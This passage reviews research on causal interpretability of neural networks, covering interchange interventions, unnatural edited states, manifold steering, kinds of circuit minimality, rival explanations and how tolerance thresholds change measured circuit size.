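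On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical features, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to inflated effects, not to better localisation. Benchmarks that count changed answers can miss this inflation, because if copying the whole state already changes every answer, a learned direction can't score any higher.

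But we can't tell from the size of an effect which pathway produced it, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0) works through a dormant unit but has the same effect as the whole state. Training towards the correct output wouldn't rule it out, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both produce 3. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has an inflated effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Comparing a learned direction with the whole state is most informative when the whole state has almost no effect, because a large effect from the direction is then hard to reconcile with ordinary mediation.

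### States that no input produces

The natural distribution is the range of internal states that ordinary inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often produce states outside it. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that copying coordinates between enough natural states will produce an unnatural state for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods produced unnatural states in experiments: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding the state with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

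Some departures from ordinary states are harmless. In the three-unit network, even copying the third unit produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 3), because the first and third units are always equal in ordinary runs. This is harmless because nothing uses the first unit. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector δ to h doesn't change the result when Wδ = 0. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A change that leaves a layer's output intact could still mislead someone studying the steps inside that layer.

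Distance from the natural states is a poor guide to whether a state is harmful. The harmless state (1, 0, 3) is 1.41 from the nearest natural state, while the harmful state (2, 1, 1), which uses the dormant unit, is only 1.22 away.

Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. A small network takes a state with four entries and assigns it to class A if any of these three units is above 0:

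u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Each class A state activates u₁ or u₂. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). In this new state, u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The network now outputs "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of u₃, which no natural state activates.

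Such a change can also have effects that a limited test will miss. In an extended version of the network, u₃ also contributes to a third answer, C, as does a signal from the context. In ordinary runs, the network answers C only if that signal exceeds 1.25, but after the intervention it answers C whenever the signal exceeds 0.75. Testing the intervention with a signal of 0.5 would not reveal this difference.

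Grant and colleagues propose training interventions to produce more natural states. For each intervention, they average the states from ordinary runs in which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the edited state should express. They then penalise the edited state for differing from this average. In the three-unit network, the average for x = 3 is (3, 0, 3). Copying along (1, 0, 1) produces exactly this state and leaves the dormant unit at 0, so the penalty would favour a direction that works through the normal pathway. That direction also includes the first unit, which does nothing.

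In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty of this kind to DAS made the edited states more natural without reducing interchange accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone cut the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues acknowledge, however, that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

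### Steering along a curve

Another way to keep interventions natural is to find the shape that natural states form and move along it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the internal states for each correct answer and found that the seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. They fitted a smooth curve through these points. Such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is called a manifold.

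Ordinary steering from Tuesday to Friday moves the state in a straight line, which cuts across the loop. Probability then jumps between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated words are sometimes more probable than any single day. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the state along the loop instead, the most probable answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday.

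They ran two tests on each of four tasks. In the first, they measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's outputs without intervention, so a lower score means more natural outputs. In the second, they chose a path through the model's natural outputs and searched for internal states that would produce it. They then compared the curve with the path of internal states they had found and with a straight line, where a score of 1 means a perfect match.

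| Task | Unnaturalness of outputs: curve | Unnaturalness of outputs: straight line | Match to the curve: path found by working backwards | Match to the curve: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The advantage in naturalness partly follows from how the curve was built. The curve passes through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, so it isn't surprising that the model gives those answers along the way. The backward search is better evidence because its target was a path through outputs, not the curve. But it covered only 32 dimensions of the space in which the curve was fitted, so paths outside those dimensions might produce the same outputs.

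They found a similar contrast in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved the internal state in a straight line between the states for two car positions, the frames showed blurred or ambiguous cars, then a jump to the final position. When they moved it along the curve, the car climbed smoothly.

The straight and curved paths start and end at the same states, so a single interchange from Tuesday to Friday can't distinguish them. An explanation on which the day varies along a straight line would pass that test but mispredict the values in between. Controllability depends on which intermediate values a researcher includes in the agreed range, and the natural states are one principled source of these values. However, Wurgaft and colleagues replace the model's state with a point on the curve, so their results don't show how small a part of that state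 would be enough to represent the day.

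## Minimality and rival explanations

A network's whole internal state meets the first three conditions, so only minimality stops an explanation from including everything. What minimality excludes depends on whether a researcher measures an explanation's size by its number of components, its number of dimensions, the information it carries or the length of its description. Under any of these measures, several different explanations may still meet the standard.

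### Four kinds of minimal circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four kinds of minimality for circuits, from weakest to strongest. Each depends on a pass-or-fail test, such as whether the circuit matches the network's output within a tolerance. Changing the tolerance can therefore change which circuit is smallest.

- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit passes, and it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
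- **Locally minimal:** the circuit passes, and removing any single component makes it fail.
- **Subset-minimal:** the circuit passes, and removing any set of components, whether one or several, makes it fail.
- **Cardinally minimal:** the circuit passes, and no circuit with fewer components does.

A toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, separates the four. It has six components, which it combines with XOR (written ⊕). XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel. The components are

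v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The network outputs x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. Removing a component means setting it to 0, and a circuit passes if it still outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Circuit | Strongest kind of minimality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁} | Cardinal | No smaller circuit passes |
| {v₂, v₄} | Subset | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither component is enough alone, but {v₁} is smaller |
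| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Local | Removing one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁} |
| All six components | Quasi | Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ changes nothing |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five makes it fail. Yet the paper uses it as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

Researchers often look for small circuits with a greedy search. They start with the whole network, try removing each component in turn, and put back any whose removal makes the circuit fail. In the toy network, the search removes only v₆, whatever order the components are tried in, and stops at five components although one would be enough. It gets stuck because adding a component to a circuit that passes can make it fail. For example, {v₁} passes but {v₁, v₂} fails.

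A test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit never turns a pass into a fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy sweep is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that two conditions together make a test monotonic. The first is that the test covers every patched value that a wide enough range of inputs can produce. The second is that any mixture of component values from different inputs is also a state that some input produces. The second condition is so demanding that even the toy network violates it, because v₂ and v₃ always agree and a mixture could make them differ.

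A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary. To find the smallest one, the paper uses blocking sets, groups of components whose removal makes the full network fail. If the test is monotonic, a circuit passes exactly when it contains at least one member of every blocking set. Finding the smallest such circuit is a standard NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often manage it. On a digit-recognition network with 31 neurons, greedy search sometimes found circuits whose size matched the lower bound calculated from blocking sets, which proves that they were as small as possible. The minimality test for the indirect-object circuit was much weaker, and passing it establishes none of these four properties.

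The smallest circuit also depends on the kind of ablation. If an experimenter gives each removed component its value from a separately chosen input instead of 0, {v₁} fails because v₂ and v₃ no longer cancel. Every other circuit that leaves out any of the first five components also fails, and the smallest circuit that passes has five components instead of one.

### Counting dimensions

The usual measure of a subspace's size is its number of dimensions, or rank. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. A prompt might call the grass "definitely purple", or mention an unverified rumour that it is purple, and then ask what colour the grass is. On the test questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false colour 89 percentage points more often when the claim sounded authoritative.

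Shih and colleagues looked for a subspace that carries this effect. Their first direction was the average difference between the model's states for authoritative and tentative prompts whose claims were true. They took up to three more from the main differences between paired prompts whose claims were false. They then swapped the natural values along these directions within each pair, at eight layers. The swap reproduced 0.33 of the gap with one direction, 0.69 with two, 0.76 with three and 0.84 with four.

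A researcher who wanted the smallest of these subspaces that mediates 80% of the effect would therefore choose the one with four dimensions. But Shih and colleagues also built subspaces after shuffling the labels that marked prompts as authoritative or tentative. All 99 shuffled versions with two dimensions did at least as well as the real one, as did 66 of the 99 with four dimensions. The second direction also did no better than the best random mixtures of the three added directions.

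The added directions affect the answer, even on questions that were not used to choose them, but the controls undermine the label "authority". Shuffling the labels may be too harsh a control, because if authority is one of the main ways in which these prompts differ, even shuffled labels would tend to recover it. There would still be no evidence that the correct labels identified anything that shuffled labels would not. In a separate experiment on the same model, exchanging values along one authority direction reproduced 0.35 of the gap, compared with at most 0.05 for control directions matched to the activations' variation. So the one direction with good evidence of specificity mediates only about a third of the effect, and the subspace that mediates most of it may not represent authority in particular.

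### Counting information

Statisticians can define the smallest representation by the information it carries rather than by its number of parts. A summary of data is sufficient for a question if the rest of the data adds nothing to the answer. (This sense of "sufficient" is unrelated to ablation.) For example, the total number of heads in a series of coin flips is sufficient for estimating the coin's unknown bias. The full sequence is also sufficient, as is a pair of totals for the first and second halves. The overall total is a minimal sufficient statistic because it can be calculated from any other sufficient summary.

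Computational mechanics extends this idea to systems that change over time. It assigns two histories to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. Suppose a system emits 0s and 1s, where 0 always follows 1 and either digit is equally likely to follow 0. Only the last digit matters for prediction, so the system has two causal states. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that this approach treats the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting a system's next steps as the canonical explanation of that system.

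The method gives a trivial result when applied only to a network's final output. If the network runs without randomness, the smallest summary of the input that predicts the output is the output itself. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways would also have the same summary.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a minimal hidden variable exists and every other suitable variable determines it. They start from the problem, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with very different internal structures. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed quantities. A hidden variable M mediates between them if they are independent once M is known. A variable T is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant.

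For example, let t, a and b be independent random bits, with X₁ = (t, a) and X₂ = (t, b). The bit t is a natural latent because each observation determines t and the two observations share nothing else. The pair (t, a) also mediates between X₁ and X₂, but it contains the extra bit a, which X₂ doesn't determine.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable. In the exact case, a redundant variable T satisfies T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given a mediator M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so M determines T. Every other mediator therefore contains at least the information in a natural latent, which makes the natural latent the minimal mediator.

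The converse also holds. X₁ is a mediator, because once it is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, and X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. So if every mediator determines a variable, then X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone determines it, which is the definition of redundancy. Two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so they can differ only in how they label the same information.

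But a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given something that each of them reveals. Two flips of a coin with unknown bias have no exact natural latent, because they are independent given the bias but neither flip reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell show that their results are robust to small errors, which matters because most interesting cases are approximate. In a gas at equilibrium, for instance, temperature is approximately a natural latent over widely separated regions.

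The theorem also depends on how a researcher divides the observations, and it concerns information rather than where that information is in the network. In the OR network, h₁ and h₂ both copy the bit x, so x is a natural latent over the two units. From this we know what information they share, but not whether an explanation should name h₁, h₂ or both.

### Counting the length of the description

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the explanation with the shortest description among those that reach a level of faithfulness set by the user. They bound the length of that description by the sum of two lengths, one for describing the network's parts and how they connect and the other for explaining what those parts mean to a person.

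The length of the technical description depends only on the network and the code used to describe it. Splitting a complicated block into simple parts shortens the description of each part but adds connections to describe. The effort of explaining the parts to a person depends on what that person already understands. A shorter technical description therefore reduces the total effort only if it saves more than it adds to the effort of explaining the parts.

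Description length could help with the alignment maps that work as lookup tables, because a separate entry for every pair of inputs takes a lot of space to write down. But it is hard to measure how much effort it takes to explain something to a person. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that shortening the description never makes the total longer, provided that the code ranks networks by how easily people understand them. They offer no experiment to test this large assumption.

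### Eighty-five circuits for one function

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one explanation can pass the field's usual tests. They note that papers on circuits routinely refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one. To check, they trained networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, and computed XOR perfectly.

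They searched this network in two ways:

1. **Circuits first.** They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold that split its activations into 0s and 1s. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.
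2. **Algorithms first.** They chose two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that carried the intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, after applying a further condition of minimality to the alignments themselves. Both algorithms had some.

The numbers grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit interpretations and 8 perfect alignments. With five, it had 910,000 circuit interpretations and 3,700 perfect alignments. These medians leave out networks in which the search found none. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

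Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, 4 of the 56 algorithms tested had perfect alignments. Two of the four were

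(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

NOT [(A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)].

The second is the first with both intermediate values negated, and the two can be aligned with the same neurons.

Other explanations disagree only about situations that never arise. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network. They fall into six groups of four, and within each group the thresholds are identical. In one group, the first hidden layer computes p = NOT (A AND B) and q = NOT (A OR B). The second layer then computes r, which is 0 only when p is 1 and q is 0, and s = p OR q. The output is "not r" on one interpretation and "s and not r" on another. These differ only when r and s are both 0, which never happens, because r is 0 only when p is 1, and s is 1 whenever p is.

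An experimenter could distinguish the two interpretations by setting both neurons to their low values and observing the output. A controllability test with a wide enough range would therefore reject at least one of them, but it would rely on a state that the network never enters by itself. Natural mediation can't distinguish them, because they make the same predictions for every ordinary run.

The six groups also disagree about thresholds, and the same network contains 59 circuits that work. This is the basis for an objection that the standard is too weak. If thousands of incompatible explanations pass, passing gives little reason to think that any one of them describes how the network works.

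The counts don't show how many explanations would meet all four conditions, because the circuits only had to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and the alignments only had to pass interchange tests. But Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred simpler or sparser ones. The toy XOR network shows why this can happen, since it has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁}, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

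### Accepting several explanations

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that several may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions assume different underlying entities but give the same predictions.

The comparison is imperfect because the two versions of mechanics make the same predictions about every experiment, whereas "not r" and "s and not r" make different predictions about one that anybody could run. When explanations make the same predictions about every relevant intervention, a researcher can report all of them and claim only what they have in common, which may be very little. In the toy network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, so they have in common only that they compute x₂, which was already clear from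 the output.

Uniqueness also matters more for monitoring a network than for editing its behaviour. Any explanation that gives control over a behaviour is enough to edit it, but a researcher who monitors the network for signs that the behaviour is about to occur needs to know which parts the network uses in ordinary runs.

### Testing what the explanation leaves out

Researchers could also add criteria to rule out more explanations. Cardinal minimality, which favors the explanation with the fewest nodes, is an obvious candidate, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring causal evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out don't matter.

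Méloux and colleagues (2026) later provided evidence for this requirement. They assembled ten simulated systems, including a gas, predators and their prey, a gene network, a compiled transformer and an old computer processor, all with well-established high-level explanations. They created invalid explanations by altering either the systems or the explanations, then tested whether more than 30 metrics could separate the valid explanations from the invalid ones. Metrics based on observed behaviour, input–output sensitivity or information were unreliable, while causal metrics did best overall.

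The researchers also planted six subtle faults that would be hard or impossible to find by observation alone. Interchange accuracy detected two of them. The only metrics to detect all six were two versions of their own causal abstraction error, which works as follows:

1. Set one or more variables in the high-level explanation to new values, and make the matching change in the detailed system.
2. In some trials, also overwrite the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.
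3. Translate the system's result into high-level terms and measure how far it is from the explanation's prediction.
4. Average the error over many interventions.

Without step 2, the same metrics missed two of the six faults. About 30 interventions were enough to detect most invalid explanations, but rare errors required more. The number needed to detect an explanation that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs is proportional to 1/p.

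This is good evidence that researchers should test the parts they leave out, although the same team designed both the winning metric and the faults. It is weaker evidence that such tests can choose between two valid explanations, because the benchmark tested only whether metrics could separate valid explanations from invalid ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment map could still pass.

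Stricter tests can also make explanations much larger. In the toy XOR network, 16 circuits pass when the components outside the circuit are set to zero, but only two pass when those components take values from separately chosen inputs. The smallest circuit is then unique, but it includes five of the six components. Overwriting v₆ with random bits would rule out that circuit too, because v₆ is harmless only while it stays at 0.

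### Comparing explanations by their implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this principle, negating an algorithm's intermediate values doesn't produce a rival explanation if the alignment maps can swap 0 and 1. The same algorithm in two different sets of neurons also counts as one interpretation if the allowed maps cover both. The principle can therefore remove many apparent rivals, but it discards information about where in the network an algorithm runs, which someone monitoring the network would want.

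No one can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They make variants of two networks by changing components outside each network's circuit, which should leave the network's interpretation intact. Then they measure how well a linear function can translate one variant's internal states into another's. If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be no more similar to other variants of its own network than to variants of the other one. Congruity is 1 when there is no such difference and 0 when variants are always more similar to those of their own network.

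They first tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand to follow six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Variants that followed the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

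They then studied indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This is encouraging because the score reproduced a known difference without using a description of either algorithm. But models in the same family also share training data, which could itself make their states similar. The method also requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and a network may have many circuits that pass.

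Another problem with the definition of equivalence is that it depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows. If any map is allowed, then under the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so all the interpretations are equivalent. If an interpretation is the circuit itself and only one map is allowed, the interpretation has only one implementation, and if any weight that affects the circuit's states changes, the network no longer implements it.

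## The choice of tolerance

The researcher chooses the tolerance ε, since nothing in the network's parameters or activations determines it. Changing ε can change which representation is the smallest one that passes.

To state the objection exactly, let best(k) be the highest score that any set of at most k components achieves on some test. As k grows, best(k) can rise or stay level but never fall. At a success threshold τ, the smallest passing circuit has size

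M_τ = the smallest k for which best(k) > τ.

Suppose that best(k) is 0.70 for one component, 0.88 for two, 0.93 for three and 0.97 for four. The circuit then has two components at a threshold of 0.85, three at 0.90 and four at 0.95. The four scores are facts about the network under that test, but the circuit has three components only if the analyst chooses a threshold between 0.88 and 0.93. A claim about size may therefore reflect the choice of threshold as much as the network.

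Setting a tolerance usually means choosing how far the output may depart from the original on any one input, and on what share of inputs it may exceed that limit. The formulas in the combined standard involve only the first choice because they allow no exceptions, but most experiments allow some and so require both.

### Equal accuracy, different sizes

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how M_τ varies between networks that perform a task equally well. In language models, they copied the outputs of a set S of attention heads, at the last token position, from a source run into a base run. The copy succeeds if the model then ranks the source's answer above the base's. The success rate μ_S is the share of prompt pairs on which this happens, and M_τ is the size of the smallest S with μ_S above τ. Because each copy either succeeds or fails,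 the only tolerance to choose is τ, the success rate that S must exceed.

This test is closer to natural mediation than to sufficiency under ablation, because the other heads keep working normally. That helps explain why the circuits it finds are so small. In GPT-2 small, three of the S-inhibition heads are enough to switch the model's answer on the indirect-object task at τ = 0.9, while the published circuit for the same task has 26 heads.

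The cleanest results come from 30 small recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd or even. Each network reads one symbol at a time and updates six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. Because each network had only six units, the researchers could copy every possible set of units in all 512 combinations of inputs, so the results contain no sampling error. At τ = 0.9, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

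They found similar variation in ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 heads. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. On indirect object identification, they ended up as follows:

| Run | Accuracy | Success rate of the best single head | Heads needed at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 |
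| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 |

The 5 is the smallest set that a search found, while the other sizes are exact for the 1,000 prompt pairs tested.

Some of these differences depend on the cut-off. Seeds 1 and 9 need two heads at 0.9 but only one at 0.85, and in seed 9 one head would have passed at 0.9 with a dozen more successes in 1,000. But seed 2 needs fewer heads than seed 5 at every cut-off from 0.24 to 0.99, so the objection doesn't affect the claim that seed 2 concentrates the answer in fewer heads.

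Circuit size also changes during training while accuracy stays almost level. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training, on four tasks. In 161 comparisons, accuracy was at least 90% at both checkpoints and differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 of these, the size of the smallest set found changed at one or more of the thresholds 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and in 66 it changed at 0.9. The search may have missed some small sets, but 33 of the 106 changes are certain because a single head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other. The head with the largest average effect, which researchers can identify without a cut-off, changed in only 21 comparisons.

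In the original run, the model itself clearly changed. From step 20,000 of training to the end, accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94% and 100%, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set found changed size twelve times over that period, ranging between one and five heads.

In another case, the changes in circuit size come mostly from the cut-off. For one model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, the best pair of heads had success rates of 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% at the last five checkpoints examined. At τ = 0.95, the circuit therefore had two heads, then three at the next three checkpoints, then two again. At τ = 0.9, the same pair passed every time. Someone who saw only the sizes at 0.95 might conclude that the model had started using a third head and later stopped, although the pair's success rate had varied by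 less than three points.

### What it costs to establish a size

The threshold also affects how many prompt pairs it takes to confirm a circuit's size. Suppose the best set of heads has a true success rate of τ + Δ, where τ is the threshold. Over n randomly drawn prompt pairs, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about √(τ(1 − τ)/n). The experimenter can distinguish the true rate from τ only when this error is small compared with Δ, so the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ².

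He and colleagues prove a precise version. Take any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually and asserts a false one with probability at most α. When Δ is small, the average number of interventions it needs is at least about

2τ(1 − τ) ln(1/α) / Δ².

With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a gap of one percentage point requires about 5,400 interventions, and a gap of half a point about 21,600. The formula doesn't include the number of heads in the circuit, so a two-head circuit just above the threshold can require far more interventions to confirm than a ten-head circuit well above it.

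They tested this on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model and task, they recorded the claims, the candidate sets of heads and the predicted cost, then ran interventions until the evidence was strong enough. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested. The other three, all about one small model at τ = 0.98, remained undecided after 200,000 interventions each, because the sets tested most often had success rates of 98.04% to 98.10%, too close to the threshold.

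It is easier to show that some set of k heads is enough than to show that no smaller set is, because the second claim requires ruling out every smaller set. At τ = 0.9, confirming that some set was enough took between 100 and about 14,000 interventions. Ruling out every single head took 672 to 2,560, and ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000. Eliminating a set that never succeeds takes only two prompt pairs, so most of the work comes from the number of sets. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs but 6.3 million sets of three, so this method of proving minimality quickly becomes impractical for larger circuits. He and colleagues could establish the exact size in only 6 of 16 combinations of model and task, and none of those circuits had more than three heads.

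Researchers usually skip such tests. They estimate each candidate's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether any estimate exceeds the threshold. This favours false positives, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In GPT-2 small and five similar models, He and colleagues considered false claims that some set of a given size passes, where the best such set falls half a point short. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts supported them 16% of the time. In the Pythia runs, estimates from 100 prompts supported 12% of all the false claims tested, but 38% of those where the best set fell short by at most two points. Their own procedure produced false claims in 0.1% of trials on the Pythia runs.

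Better statistics can therefore show whether a circuit passes at 0.9, but they give no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.95. Both problems are worst for circuits just above the threshold, which take many samples to confirm and would be excluded by a slightly stricter threshold. Reporting the gap Δ along with the circuit's size would warn readers about both.

### When the cut-off changes the conclusion

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows that the choice of cut-off can change which of two models appears simpler. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the model's inputs to make it fail and the model learns to resist. Afterwards, the two copies had almost the same accuracy on indirect object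 identification, 99.6% and 99.4%.

Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections in each model by their estimated importance. The circuit of size k kept the top k connections and replaced the values of the others with those from a sentence with the names swapped. The table lists the first size tested at which the circuit recovered a given share of the model's logit difference.

| Share recovered | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
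|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

When the requirement is 70%, the ordinary model's circuit is about half the size of the other circuit, but at 95% it is eight times as large. Small differences in score can have a large effect on measured size. The ordinary model's circuit recovered 87% with 1,000 edges, 89% with 2,000 and 90% with 4,000, so relaxing the requirement from 90% to 87% would cut its measured size by three quarters.

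The table's results are more reliable at the high fidelity levels than at the low ones. Elimadi repeated the comparison with other strengths of adversarial training and a second set of training texts. At 90% and 95%, the adversarially trained models always needed fewer edges than the ordinary model. At 70%, one of them tied with the ordinary model, and on the second set of texts the order was reversed. The circuit sizes tested were also roughly a factor of two apart, so the difference at 70% is only one step between tested sizes. The evidence is good that adversarial training made high-fidelity circuits smaller, but it had no consistent effect at lower levels.

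Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, arguing that it doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough. That would remove the reversal at 70%, but 85% is itself a cut-off, and the result changes from a tie at 85% to a fourfold difference at 90%. A single ranking method found these circuits, so smaller ones may exist at any level.

Tolerance can affect which components an explanation includes even when its size barely changes. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studied a published computer model of walking in fruit flies. The model has 4,604 neurons and is based on a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Earlier researchers had reduced it to 148 neurons: the one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which connect other neurons.

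Mahdavi and colleagues kept different sets of neurons, fixed the rest at zero and measured how much the rhythm of the motor neurons deteriorated. They averaged this loss over 32 random draws of the model's parameters. The published set had an average loss of 0.017. Removing any one of its three interneurons raised the loss to 0.912 and destroyed the rhythm in every draw. At a tolerance of 0.05, the published set passed, and no other set they found of the same size or smaller did.

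The search also found two alternative sets, of 148 and 149 neurons, that exclude neuron 1167, one of the three interneurons. These sets lost 0.078 and 0.090, so they fail at a tolerance of 0.05 but pass at 0.10. At the looser tolerance, at least three different sets of nearly the same size are sufficient. Someone using 0.05 would probably call neuron 1167 indispensable, even though neuron 86 can take its place at 0.10.

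It also matters whether the tolerance applies to the average or to each case. The published set lost 0.332 in its worst draw, far more than 0.05. Of the sets tested, only the published one plus neuron 86 stayed within 0.05 both on average and in every draw, with a worst loss of 0.004. Because the combined standard requires the tolerance to hold "for every" case, it would favour this set of 149 neurons over the published 148. All of these results come from a simulation, and Mahdavi and colleagues couldn't check every possible set of three interneurons.

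### Reporting the whole curve

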